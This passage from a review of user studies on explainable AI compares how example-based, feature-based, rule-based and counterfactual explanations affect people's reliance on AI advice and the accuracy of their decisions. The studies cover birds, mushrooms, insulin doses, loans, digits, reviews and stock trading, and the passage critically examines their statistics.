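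Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw examples and compared their reliance on the AI with that of other groups. When people were wrong and the AI was right, those who saw examples switched to the AI's answer more often than those who saw features (RAIR was about 17 points higher, 99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9). But when they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their own answer more often than people who saw no explanation (RSR was about 13 points lower, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6).

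A rough calculation shows how these two effects cancel out. Suppose a person at first gets 60% of the pictures right, whether or not the AI also gets them right. The person would then start with 2.8 wrong answers on the 7 pictures the AI gets right, and 3 right answers on the 5 it gets wrong. RAIR is the share of those 2.8 wrong answers that the person corrects by switching to the AI's answer, and 1 − RSR is the share of the 3 right answers that the person loses by switching.

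| Explanation | Pictures gained | Pictures lost | Net gain | Net gain as a share of 12 | Gain measured in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 6.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Features | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 3.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Examples | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 6.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Both combined | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 4.9 points | 5.5 points |

The estimates are close to the measured gains. Examples led to about 0.2 more useful switches per person than no explanation did, and about 0.3 more harmful ones, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

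Whether examples help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it had been right on 10 of the 12 pictures and people had kept the same RAIR and RSR, those who saw examples would have finished nearly 2 points ahead of those who saw no explanation, but nearly 3 points behind if it had been right on only 4. People might rely differently on a better or worse AI, but the same examples could still look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another just because the researchers chose different cases.

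The rates are imprecise. Each person's rate was based on about three relevant pictures, so a single decision could change it by about 33 percentage points, and the standard deviations were between 24 and 37 points. Casolin and colleagues calculated the rates for each person and then averaged them. Schemmer and colleagues had pooled everyone's decisions, which gives more weight in RAIR to people who start with more wrong answers to correct. Averaging by person avoids this, but some people have no relevant cases. Casolin and colleagues gave them a score of 50%, which moves a group's average towards that figure. They also chose their comparisons after seeing the data, so the findings need repeating.

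The feature group had the lowest RAIR, but it was not significantly lower than that of the group with no explanation. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on fake reviews, by contrast, feature-based explanations raised RAIR without significantly changing RSR. Casolin and colleagues suggest that the type of task may matter, since the fake-review experiment used text with two possible answers and theirs used images with many.

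On average, all four groups appeared to achieve complementary performance, since they were more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers. These averages combine participants who started below the AI's accuracy with participants who started at or above it. The weaker participants improved with the AI's help but did not end up significantly more accurate than it. The stronger participants stayed ahead of the AI, but only those who saw no explanation also improved, and the evidence for their improvement was weak.

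### Understanding the AI without resisting it

The second part of the experiment was a forward simulation, in which participants saw four new photographs and tried to predict the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. Casolin and colleagues called an explanation high-quality if both neighbouring photographs showed the species the AI had suggested, and low-quality if only one did. For the feature group, they gave the highlighting on each picture the same label as that picture's neighbours.

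When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples predicted its suggestion 33.6 points more accurately than people who saw features. When the AI was right and the explanation was low-quality, their predictions were 29.1 points less accurate than those of people who saw features. High-quality examples therefore made the AI's mistakes easier to predict. Yet people who saw examples were more likely to accept those mistakes in the first part of the experiment, where almost all the explanations were high-quality.

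These results are less contradictory than they seem. Two photographs of the suggested species nearly reveal the AI's answer, so a person can predict it without understanding how the AI reached it, as Casolin and colleagues acknowledge. The same photographs can make a wrong answer convincing. If the AI confuses two similar-looking sparrows, the nearest neighbours will probably show the wrong one. A participant who compares them with the new photograph finds a good match and changes their answer.

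The experiment was a difficult test for examples. Everyone had a reference picture of each species, so even people who got no explanation could compare the bird with photographs. The neighbours added two more pictures, chosen by the system whose answer people were judging.

### Mushrooms and wrong advice

Examples did better in an experiment where 501 potential users of a mushroom-identification app decided which mushrooms to pick (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 2024). The experiment compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most raise the network's score for its answer. A third kind of explanation listed visual concepts the network had detected.

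Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. According to Casolin and colleagues, this was only because people caught more wrong advice, and the heatmaps had no significant effect. In the bird experiment, by contrast, examples made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

The results varied between mushrooms, which may help to explain the disagreement. Humer and colleagues found that all the explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. When the AI wrongly calls a mushroom edible, showing its nearest neighbours as examples exposes the mistake if they look plainly different, but makes it more believable if they look almost identical. The average effect of examples could therefore depend on how many of the AI's mistakes in the experiment were of each kind.

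Errors in this task also differ in severity, since eating a poisonous mushroom can be fatal, while leaving an edible one in the ground only means missing a meal. An explanation that helps people reject wrong advice could therefore be useful here even if it doesn't help them accept right advice.

In an earlier mushroom study, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues gave one group both heatmaps and examples. This group made better decisions than a group with no explanations and trusted the AI more appropriately. Knowledge of mushrooms, knowledge of AI and extra information about how the system worked had no detectable effect on performance. The study cannot separate the effects of the examples and the heatmaps, but given the later experiment, the examples probably helped more.

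*Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* reports another advantage for examples on photographs. Its 320 lay participants and 11 experts accepted or rejected an AI's labels for pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. Some pictures contained adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to fool a model. Examples suit this task well because someone who has never seen a particular breed can still notice that the animal in the picture doesn't look like the dogs in the examples.

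### Examples that mislead

In a study by Morrison and colleagues, as described by Casolin and colleagues, participants with different levels of expertise identified birds with the help of an AI. The AI explained its suggestions either by describing features in words or by showing example photographs. The researchers varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertively the AI gave its advice.

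Examples that did not match the AI's suggestion were especially misleading. Casolin and colleagues infer that participants may have decided whether to trust the AI by checking whether the pictures matched its answer. This check fails when the AI names the right bird but shows pictures of another species.

It also fails when the AI is wrong and its pictures match its answer. Bird experts were more easily misled in this situation than other participants, perhaps because they are better at seeing real resemblances between species and so find the pictures more persuasive. If so, expertise helps people notice similarities, but not necessarily judge which ones matter.

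The study does not show whether examples mislead people more than features do. Morrison and colleagues avoided comparing the two directly because one kind of explanation used words and the other used pictures, and the two may not have contained the same information. RSR was nearly the same with both. The AI was considerably more accurate than many of the participants, so following it was usually a good strategy whatever the explanation showed.

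One remedy may be to show examples of more than one possible answer. Neighbours that all belong to the predicted species can show that the AI's answer is plausible, but not that another species would fit better. *PCNN* (2023) tested this with photographs of birds. One version showed five neighbours from the species the AI ranked most likely, and the other showed one neighbour from each of five highly ranked species. Each participant judged whether the AI was right on 30 photographs, drawn from a set in which it was right on exactly half. Participants judged more accurately when the neighbours came from several likely species.

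Lai and Tan's example group had also seen one example of each possible answer, but reviews are harder to compare than photographs.

### Adjusting examples to fit the case

Examples drawn from tables of data are also hard to use because even the nearest past case usually differs from the present one in several ways, and the user has to work out whether those differences matter. Estate agents face the same problem when they value a house by comparing it with similar houses that have sold, and they solve it by adjusting the known price for each difference. If a similar house sold for £300,000, and the house for sale has an extra bedroom worth £25,000 and an older kitchen that takes off £10,000, the estimate is £315,000.

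Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, apply this method to explanations of AI predictions. They tested four versions:

1. Similar cases with their known values and no adjustment.
2. Similar cases with a straight trend line fitted across them.
3. Similar cases with linear adjustments, which use LIME to estimate how much each difference should change the value.
4. Similar cases with "trace" adjustments, which change the similar case step by step until it matches the present one and follow the AI's prediction along the way.

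The invented loan applicant Carla shows why the last two can give different answers. Carla has been in her job for ten months and wants to borrow 60% of a year's income. Suppose the loan officer sees a past applicant who had the same savings but had been in the job for three years and borrowed 30% of a year's income. The bank's model gives the past applicant a 22% chance of default.

With linear adjustments, the officer adds a fixed amount for each difference. If LIME is run around the past applicant with the same settings as in Carla's earlier example, the officer adds 15 points for the shorter time in the job and 10 for the larger loan. The result is 47%, which is below the 50% line and suggests that Carla will repay.

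With trace adjustments, the officer sees the model's prediction after each change. Cutting the time in the job to ten months raises the prediction from 22% to 32%. Increasing the loan to 60% of a year's income then raises it to 62%, which is the model's actual prediction for Carla. The steps therefore show the interaction between time in the job and loan size, which a single set of feature scores hides.

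A real model has many more features, and countless routes could connect one case to another. The software looks for a route whose steps stay close to the model's predictions and change few features at a time. It also favors routes in which each feature changes only once and the values move steadily in one direction, so that the user doesn't see a prediction rise and then fall for no obvious reason. These aims can conflict, because a route with fewer steps is easier to read but follows a complicated model less closely.

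Zhang and colleagues first simulated how closely each of the four versions matched the AI. They then watched how people used the versions and where they struggled, and ran a larger user study. Trace adjustments matched the AI most closely, led to the most accurate answers from participants and had the narrowest ranges of uncertainty.

This result is promising for examples on tabular data, where Wang and Yin had found them less useful than feature contributions. But all four versions included similar cases, so the experiment shows how to improve examples, not whether they are better than feature scores alone. Trace adjustments also combine the two kinds of explanation, because each step shows the effect of changing a feature. In the bird experiment, adding features to examples did not help, but the highlighting there largely repeated what the pictures already showed. A trace also shows how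 much each difference changes the prediction, which an example alone does not show.

Like feature scores, however, a trace describes only the model, and it ends at the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

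## Decision experiments testing rules against examples, features or no explanation

Rules did well when people had to predict a model's output, at least in the study that introduced anchors. Three later experiments tested rules in decision tasks, one against examples, one against a prediction with no explanation, and one against LIME and counterfactuals. Adding rules to the AI's advice did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate in any of the three.

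### Advice on insulin doses

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI*, using a system they invented to advise people with type 1 diabetes on whether to change their usual insulin dose before a meal. The right dose depends on circumstances such as exercise, illness and sleep.

Both kinds of explanation were contrastive, meaning they compared the system's advice with an alternative it had not given. In the paper's temperature illustration, the rule sets a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. The example-based version describes two past days, one at 7 degrees when a lower dose proved correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose proved correct.

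Unlike anchors, these rules were partly counterfactual. An anchor gives only conditions under which the prediction stays the same, but these rules also gave a condition under which the advice would change. The researchers also wrote them by hand for a system whose workings they knew exactly, whereas software that explains a real model has to estimate its rules.

The first experiment tested understanding in 45 healthy volunteers, split into three groups of 15 that saw rules, examples or no explanation. Everyone went through 18 practice situations, each described by three factors such as hours of sleep or planned alcohol intake, and saw the system's advice for each. They then had to predict the advice for 30 new situations and name the factor that decided it.

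People who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the decisive factor than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < 0.001). People who had seen examples did no better than those with no explanation. The group with no explanation got nearly 70% right, compared with 33% by guessing. Neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264).

To predict the system's advice at 28 degrees, a person has to know that temperature is the deciding factor and also remember the threshold and the direction of the effect. Most participants who saw explanations said they had difficulty applying them to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. The rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling did not correlate with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

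### Following advice that is often wrong

The second experiment, with 45 other people, tested decisions. The correct doses followed the rules of the first experiment, but the system now used the wrong threshold for three of the six factors that mattered:

| Factor | Effect on the dose | True threshold | System's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise | Lower | Over 17 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
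| Temperature | Higher | Over 26 °C | Over 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Over 3 on a scale | Over 4 on a scale |

At 29 degrees, for example, the patient needed a higher dose, but the system did not advise one. Participants could discover such gaps during the 18 practice situations, because they learned after each decision whether it was correct. The system was right in 12 of the 18. Participants then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice and, in two of the groups, its explanations.

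This should have been a good test for rules. A rule stating the system's threshold of 31 degrees would have exposed the error to anyone who had noticed in practice that 29 degrees already called for a higher dose. Examples shown with their true outcomes can, in theory, also show people where a model fails, but here both examples were always cases the system had got right.

Rules (p = 0.049) and examples (p < 0.001) both made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did, although the advice was right only two times in three. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to be persuasive because they show past successes, and rules to improve decisions without persuading people much. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.192).

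Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, and highest with examples. The explanations may have produced this pattern just by persuading people to follow the advice more often, without helping them spot the system's errors. If advice on a two-option decision is right two times in three, following it ten percentage points more often, regardless of whether it is right, raises accuracy by about three points.

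### What 15 people per group can show

A p-value of 0.192 means that if explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in five. This result does not show that the three groups were equally accurate.

An experiment with two groups of 15 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, as they did in one group of the next experiment, the explanation would have to add about ten points, or three more correct decisions out of 30. The study could easily have missed a gain of four or five points, which would be useful to a hospital or a bank. The kind of explanation accounted for 7.7% of the variation in accuracy, and detecting an effect of that size reliably would have taken about 40 people per group.

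Despite the small groups, the rules' effect on naming the decisive factor and the examples' effect on following the advice were both large enough to stand out clearly, though small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The evidence that rules persuade people to follow the advice is weaker. Its p-value of 0.049 comes from an analysis that excludes one member of the rule group, who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion changed the results. The experiment also did not establish whether examples persuade people more than rules do (p = 0.068).

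The uncertainty matters when comparing this study with others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 estimates of the effect of adding explanations to a prediction. The largest gain came from the insulin experiment, and the largest loss from an experiment with anchors.

### Anchors added to a prediction

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 online workers for that experiment. Half judged whether a person had a high income, and half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor. After 10 practice cases, everyone judged 50 more, rating their confidence each time and then learning whether they were right. Both answers were correct equally often, so guessing would have scored 50%.

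The AI was right on an average of 83.9% of the income cases that participants saw and 69.2% of the reoffending cases. The prediction improved people's accuracy only on income, and the anchors did not improve it significantly further on either task:

| Comparison of accuracy | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone against no AI | Higher (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Prediction with anchor against no AI | Higher (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
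| Prediction with anchor against prediction alone | No significant difference (p = 0.28) | No significant difference |

On reoffending, none of the three comparisons showed a significant difference (all p > 0.75). People without AI were right 63.7% of the time, and accepting every prediction would have raised that by only about five and a half percentage points, so there was little to gain. Average accuracy across all six groups was 65.7%.

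In the income results, people with anchors were clearly more accurate than people with no AI, but nearly all of that advantage could have come from the prediction. Without the group that saw only predictions, the results would have seemed to show that anchors helped.

Anchors also did not change how often people followed the AI (p = 0.62). People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but anchors did not significantly improve that ability. The AI's predictions about reoffending were wrong three times in ten, and the rule would not have shown participants which ones were wrong, because an anchor describes only the model.

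Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI on the 50 cases they judged. When predicting reoffending, 10 of the 50 people who saw the prediction alone beat the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw anchors. Anchors may have made it harder to beat the AI, but the counts are so small that chance could explain the difference.

The null result may be because people barely used the rules. The median participant finished all 60 cases, including practice, in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds to read each case, decide, rate confidence and see the result. Adding an anchor did not meaningfully increase response time, which could mean that people read the short rules quickly or ignored them. Of the people in the AI groups who described their strategy, 80 mentioned only the facts of the case, 39 mentioned combining the facts with the AI, and 16 said they mainly relied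 on the AI.

Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per group, so their comparison between predictions with and without anchors could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. It could have missed a gain of two or three points. They argue that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result, but this is true only of large effects.

### The accuracy of the AI

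The strongest predictor of people's accuracy was the accuracy of the AI they worked with. Each participant judged a random selection of cases, so the AI was right more often for some people than for others. This difference accounted for 28% of the variation in people's accuracy, while showing an anchor made no significant difference. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a bank with a limited budget should improve its model before adding rules to the screen.

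However, the comparison probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI did better for some participants because they drew different cases, and cases that are easy for a model are often easy for people too. Someone with no AI would probably also have scored higher on those cases. The analysis left out the groups without AI, whose scores could have shown how much of the relationship came from the cases.

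### Four loan applications

In the third experiment, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared anchors with two other kinds of explanation. The setting was predictive process monitoring, which uses records of the steps taken so far to predict how a case will end. They trained a model on loan applications to a Dutch financial institution. The model was right 85% of the time, but to vary how accurate participants believed it was, they told half of them that its accuracy was 96% and the other half 63%.

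The researchers considered training one good model and one poor one, but the two produced very different explanations. They instead changed only the stated accuracy, so they could show everyone the same predictions and, within each explanation type, the same explanations.

The analysis covers 179 people, including students, doctoral researchers and online workers. Each saw four applications with the AI's predictions and decided whether to accept or reject each one, once before seeing an explanation and once after. The explanation came from LIME, anchors or DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. The AI was right on two of the four applications, so always following it would give a score of 2, the same as the average score from tossing a coin.

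| Explanation and stated accuracy | Correct before, out of 4 | Correct after, out of 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 96% | 2.14 | 2.21 | +0.07 |
| LIME, 63% | 2.13 | 2.45 | +0.32 |
| Anchors, 96% | 2.27 | 2.23 | −0.03 |
| Anchors, 63% | 2.39 | 2.52 | +0.13 |
| Counterfactuals, 96% | 1.70 | 1.85 | +0.15 |
| Counterfactuals, 63% | 2.39 | 2.84 | +0.45 |

With both levels of stated accuracy combined, counterfactuals added 0.31 correct decisions out of four (p = 0.002). LIME added about 0.20 (p = 0.096) and anchors about 0.05 (p = 0.689).

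People who saw LIME also agreed with the AI less often afterwards, by 0.27 decisions out of four (p = 0.025). Whether this is good depends on which predictions they stopped following. Because two predictions were right and two were wrong, the scores and the agreement figures together give the answer:

| Explanation | Right predictions followed, out of 2 | Wrong predictions followed, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
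| LIME | 1.72 before, 1.68 after | 1.58 before, 1.35 after |
| Anchors | 1.77 before, 1.82 after | 1.44 before, 1.44 after |
| Counterfactuals | 1.72 before, 1.91 after | 1.65 before, 1.53 after |

After seeing LIME's scores, people rejected more of the wrong predictions and accepted almost as many of the right ones, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Anchors had almost no effect. In this experiment and that of Alufaisan and colleagues, both much larger than the insulin study, rules did not make people significantly more likely to follow the AI.

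Even so, people liked the rules best. Average satisfaction with anchors was 3.80 out of 5 when the stated accuracy was 96% and 3.61 when it was 63%. Counterfactuals scored lowest, at 3.41 and 3.19, and people found them slightly harder to understand. A bank that chose between the three by asking its loan officers would probably have picked the rules, which changed accuracy least. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also preferred the explanation that was worse for noticing the AI's errors.

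### How far to trust the counterfactual result

The three groups who had read that the AI was 96% accurate performed differently even before they saw any explanations. The group that would later see counterfactuals averaged 1.70 correct decisions, while the other two averaged 2.14 and 2.27. All three had seen the same material up to that point, so the difference must come from chance or a flaw in how people were placed in groups.

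Chae and colleagues also report that people made better first decisions when they believed the AI was less accurate (p = 0.026), and suggest that a high stated accuracy made people too trusting. But the difference comes almost entirely from the two counterfactual groups, because of the same low score: the group told the AI was 96% accurate started at 1.70, and the group told 63% started at 2.39. Among everyone else, the averages were about 2.20 and 2.26. If a high stated accuracy had made people too trusting, they should also have agreed with the AI more often at first, but initial agreement did not differ significantly between the two levels.

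The low start does not fully explain the gain from counterfactuals, since most of that gain came from the group that started at 2.39. But it does make the comparison with anchors less impressive, because people who saw counterfactuals and people who saw anchors both finished with an average of 2.38 correct decisions across the two levels of stated accuracy.

The design also lacked a group that decided twice without seeing an explanation in between. People sometimes correct themselves on a second look, so some of the improvement in every group may not have come from the explanations.

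The loan data were partly artificial. The original records lacked details such as income, employment status, credit score and age, so the researchers added them. They generated half of the values at random, unrelated to whether the applicant got the loan, and half from rules so that the explanations would have something useful to show. A participant who knew that lenders favour high credit scores could therefore apply that knowledge correctly and still be wrong. This is a particular problem for testing feature scores and rules, which in theory mainly help people who can compare them with what they know about the task.

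All participants also judged the same four applications, only two of which had wrong predictions. An explanation that happened to reveal the error in one of those two could raise a whole group's score. Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of applications.

The study ran 27 tests of whether explanations changed people's accuracy, agreement or confidence, and the paper mentions no correction for running so many. Chance alone would make one or two of them significant on average. Four were significant, but they were two findings that each appeared twice, once among everyone who saw that kind of explanation and once among those who read 63%. The strictest standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.0019. The gain from counterfactuals narrowly misses that threshold and would pass a milder correction, but LIME's effect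 on agreement misses the threshold by a wide margin.

None of the 27 tests compared one kind of explanation with another, and a significant gain for counterfactuals alongside no significant gain for anchors does not show that counterfactuals are better. The difference between the two gains was 0.26 correct decisions, with a margin of error of about 0.31 either way, according to a rough calculation from the reported effect sizes. The same kind of calculation suggests that the true effect of anchors could be anything from a loss of 0.20 correct decisions to a gain of 0.30, and the upper end is almost as large as the gain measured for counterfactuals. This experiment suggests that people may use anchors and counterfactuals differently, but it had too few people and cases to settle the matter. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, puts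 the two in a single category because anchors describe changes that leave the prediction as it is and counterfactuals describe changes that reverse it.

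## Decision experiments with all three kinds in one task

Most of the experiments so far tested only one or two of the three kinds of explanation, so a ranking of all three would have to combine results from different tasks, AIs and participants. Five experiments compare them more directly, because each tested examples, features and something like a rule on a single task. All five also had a condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

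| Task | People | Decisions each | Examples | Features | Rule or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 659 | 1 | Three similar digits | Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | Caption describing the digit's shape |
| Online reviews | 665 | 1 | Three similar reviews | Ten highlighted words (LIME) | Lists of words for and against each answer |
| Stock trading | 184 | 4 | Three similar past days | Table of SHAP scores | If-then rule |
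| Everyday questions | 286 | 14 | Three short stories with answers | Relevance score for each detail | Decision tree |
| Loan applications | 288 | 8 | Three similar applicants | SHAP bars | Anchor |

Only the stock and loan experiments used if-then rules. The captions for digits just described a shape, and the word lists for reviews were LIME scores in another layout, so the digit and review results provide little evidence about if-then rules.

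### Handwritten digits and online reviews

Cau and colleagues ran the first two experiments with the same design. Participants either named a digit or judged whether a Yelp review was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision with the AI's answer on the screen. One group saw only that answer, and three other groups each also saw one kind of explanation.

The AI was right on half of the items, and the researchers chose items on which it was either confident or uncertain. To measure its confidence, they ran each item through the AI's neural network 100 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and checked how much the answers varied. Participants did not see the result, so they could judge the AI's confidence only from its answer and the explanation. When the AI was uncertain, only about 22% of people who saw an explanation recognised this, for both digits and reviews.

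The AI's confidence nevertheless changed the effect of the explanations. The table shows how each display changed the odds of agreeing with the AI (the number of people who agreed divided by the number who did not). If half of the people without an explanation agree, multiplying the odds by 3.8 raises agreement to 79%, and multiplying them by 0.3 lowers it to 23%.

| Odds of agreement, compared with no explanation | Digits, AI confident | Digits, AI uncertain | Reviews, AI confident | Reviews, AI uncertain |
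|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | × 3.8 | × 3.7 | No clear change | × 2.8 |
| Heatmap or highlighted words | × 0.3 | × 5.3 | × 0.4 | × 5.1 |
| Caption or word lists | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | × 2.7 |

Examples made people more willing to accept the AI's answer about digits at both levels of confidence. When the AI was confident, this cut the odds of a correct final answer to about a fifth of what they were without an explanation (p = 0.002). The drop came from cases where the AI was confident but wrong, in which the odds fell to about an eighth. Captions also reduced accuracy when the AI was confident (p = 0.034), but heatmaps did not.

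As with the bird photographs, a likely reason is that the neighbours usually belong to the class the AI predicted. For example, a badly drawn 4 that the network classifies as a 9 appears beside three similar 9s.

The paper concludes that examples caused over-reliance in both experiments, but the evidence from the experiment with reviews is weaker. In that experiment, examples increased agreement with the AI only when the AI was uncertain, highlighted words increased agreement at least as much, and no display significantly changed accuracy.

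The digit result has a more serious weakness because the researchers used different images for the examples, heatmaps and captions. For confident mistakes, roughly 40 people judged two images with examples, and a similar number judged two other images with heatmaps. A single very convincing wrong answer could account for much of the difference.

The effect of highlighting is harder to dismiss because it appeared with both digits and reviews. Highlighting made people agree less with a confident AI and more with an uncertain one, the opposite of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a confident network often relies on a small part of an image or a few words, which people see as weak evidence, but the experiments did not test this.

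People's confidence in their own judgement may also have limited the effect of any explanation, since someone who already feels sure has little reason to study one. Of the 284 participants who felt confident about a difficult review, 211 were wrong, as were 92 of the 215 who felt confident about a difficult digit.

### Stock trading

Cau and colleagues chose share trading for their experiment, a task that is hard for both people and AI. The 184 participants, who had little or no trading experience, decided whether to buy or sell shares in four companies. They earned £0.50 for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted whether the share price would be higher a week later and was right about 71% of the time on test data.

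The screen showed a price chart, five market indicators, the AI's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. The example-based explanation showed three past days with similar indicators and the AI's prediction for each. The feature-based explanation coloured each indicator red if it pointed to a rise and blue if it pointed to a fall, with stronger colours for larger SHAP scores. The rule-based explanation listed the rule's conditions and how much less precise the rule would be without each one.

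Each person made one decision with each kind of explanation and one without any, and the researchers randomised which display went with which case. This avoids the main weakness of the digit experiment.

| Explanation | Accuracy, low confidence | Accuracy, high confidence | Accuracy, all decisions | Right predictions followed, high confidence | Wrong predictions followed, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
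| None | 52.4% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 39% | 63% |
| Examples | 48.1% | 43.0% | 45.3% | 39% | 53% |
| Features | 38.4% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 46% | 41% |
| Rule | 40.9% | 50.5% | 46.0% | 55% | 54% |

The paper states some of these percentages directly. The others follow from its regression coefficients and standard errors, which are detailed enough to show how many decisions each percentage is based on.

Cau and colleagues conclude that features and rules improve decisions when the AI is confident, and that showing no explanation is better when it isn't. The first three columns support this, but the gains at high confidence and the losses at low confidence almost cancel out. Across all 734 decisions, results with the four displays were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, and all were worse than tossing a coin.

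The regression also does not establish the claim that features and rules beat examples when the AI is confident, because it compared each display only with no explanation. Its significant results (p = 0.006 for features and p = 0.021 for rules) mean that a rise in confidence changed accuracy more favourably with these displays than with none. Compared directly at high confidence, features led examples by 9.5 points and rules led them by 7.5, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

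Much of the apparent benefit comes from how badly people did without an explanation when the AI was confident. They followed 63% of its wrong predictions and only 39% of its right ones. Nothing in the design explains this difference, so chance probably played a part.

The last two columns also show that when the AI was confident and people saw a rule, they followed right and wrong predictions about equally often, so the rule did not help them tell the two apart. Features did slightly better, as people followed right predictions five points more often than wrong ones.

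Cau and Spano later cited this experiment as evidence that people over-rely on a confident but wrong AI more with examples than with features or rules. The figures suggest more over-reliance with examples than with features, but not more than with rules, and people followed wrong predictions most often when they had no explanation. The over-reliance that examples produced with digits therefore did not clearly recur with stocks.

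### Everyday questions

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divided 286 people into eight groups. Each participant read 14 short stories about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as what the character would probably prefer or do next. A virtual assistant suggested an answer and was wrong on five of the 14. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question.

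One group saw a relevance score for each detail in the story, another saw three similar stories with their answers, and a third saw a decision tree with three true-or-false checks. The other groups saw one of the following:

- a counterfactual sentence describing how the story would have to change for the next most likely answer to be right
- a sentence naming the most relevant detail
- the probability of each answer
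- the percentage of experts who had supposedly chosen each answer
- no explanation

The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when the assistant was wrong, the explanation supported its wrong answer. Writing them by hand kept their quality high, but because there was no model, the experiment could not test whether an explanation exposes a model's faults.

The groups did not differ significantly on the objective measures. People answered about equally accurately with every display, took similar amounts of time, and were about equally likely to accept the assistant's suggestions, both right and wrong. This is disappointing for features and decision trees in particular, because people could check them against their own knowledge of everyday life.

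The subjective results did differ. Participants rated how clear and usable the explanations were in a 30-question survey with a maximum score of 210, and filled in a separate survey about trust.

| Display | Rating of the explanations | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar stories | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the main detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| Relevance scores | 167 | 61.8 |
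| Expert percentages | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated probabilities significantly lower than all six other explanations, and they rated counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation. Ratings of similar stories, relevance scores and decision trees did not differ significantly from one another. None of the differences in trust was significant.

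Silva and colleagues also found that people who rated the explanations more highly answered slightly more accurately, and concluded that explainability improves performance. The correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Participants gave their ratings after seeing how many questions they had got right, so a good score may have led them to rate the explanations more highly.

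### Loan applications: the planned tests

Cau and Spano's experiment is the closest of the five to the loan officer's decision. Its 288 participants, most of them unfamiliar with lending, formed six groups of about 48. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test data. Each of the other four saw the same information plus a different kind of explanation: three neighbours with the AI's prediction for each, SHAP bars, an anchor, or three counterfactual versions of the application made with DiCE.

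Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it, seeing the case and the AI's advice together. The AI was right on five of the last eight (62.5%). Each correct decision in this round earned 12 pence.

The researchers had predicted that features would give the highest accuracy. Because they planned five tests of this kind, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by five and required p-values below 0.01. No explanation had a significant effect on accuracy at that threshold. Features came fairly close (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals closer (p = 0.015), while examples and anchors showed no comparable effect.

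These figures use the group with no AI as the baseline, so even a p-value below 0.01 would not have shown that the explanation itself helped. Cau and Spano also compared the groups in pairs and found no significant differences in accuracy.

The neighbours had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or how hard people found the task. They and the counterfactuals appeared in nearly identical tables, each with three rows and the differences from the application highlighted. If the neighbours' table was too much to read, the counterfactuals' table should have been too.

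### The later analyses of counterfactuals

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. This claim is based on exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after the planned tests to see whether each display's effect differed between right and wrong predictions.

Counterfactuals helped most when the AI was wrong, multiplying the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 (p = 0.0015). This is an effect of 0.87 in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. When the AI was right, another term in the regression (−0.84) reduced the effect almost to zero, at 0.03. The finding comes from only three applications, but if it is real, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice.

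The abstract also states that counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI when it was right. But in a decision with two options, following a right prediction is the same as deciding correctly, and accuracy barely improved on those cases. The reliance result (p = 0.005) more probably reflects less agreement with wrong predictions, which widens the gap in agreement between right and wrong predictions.

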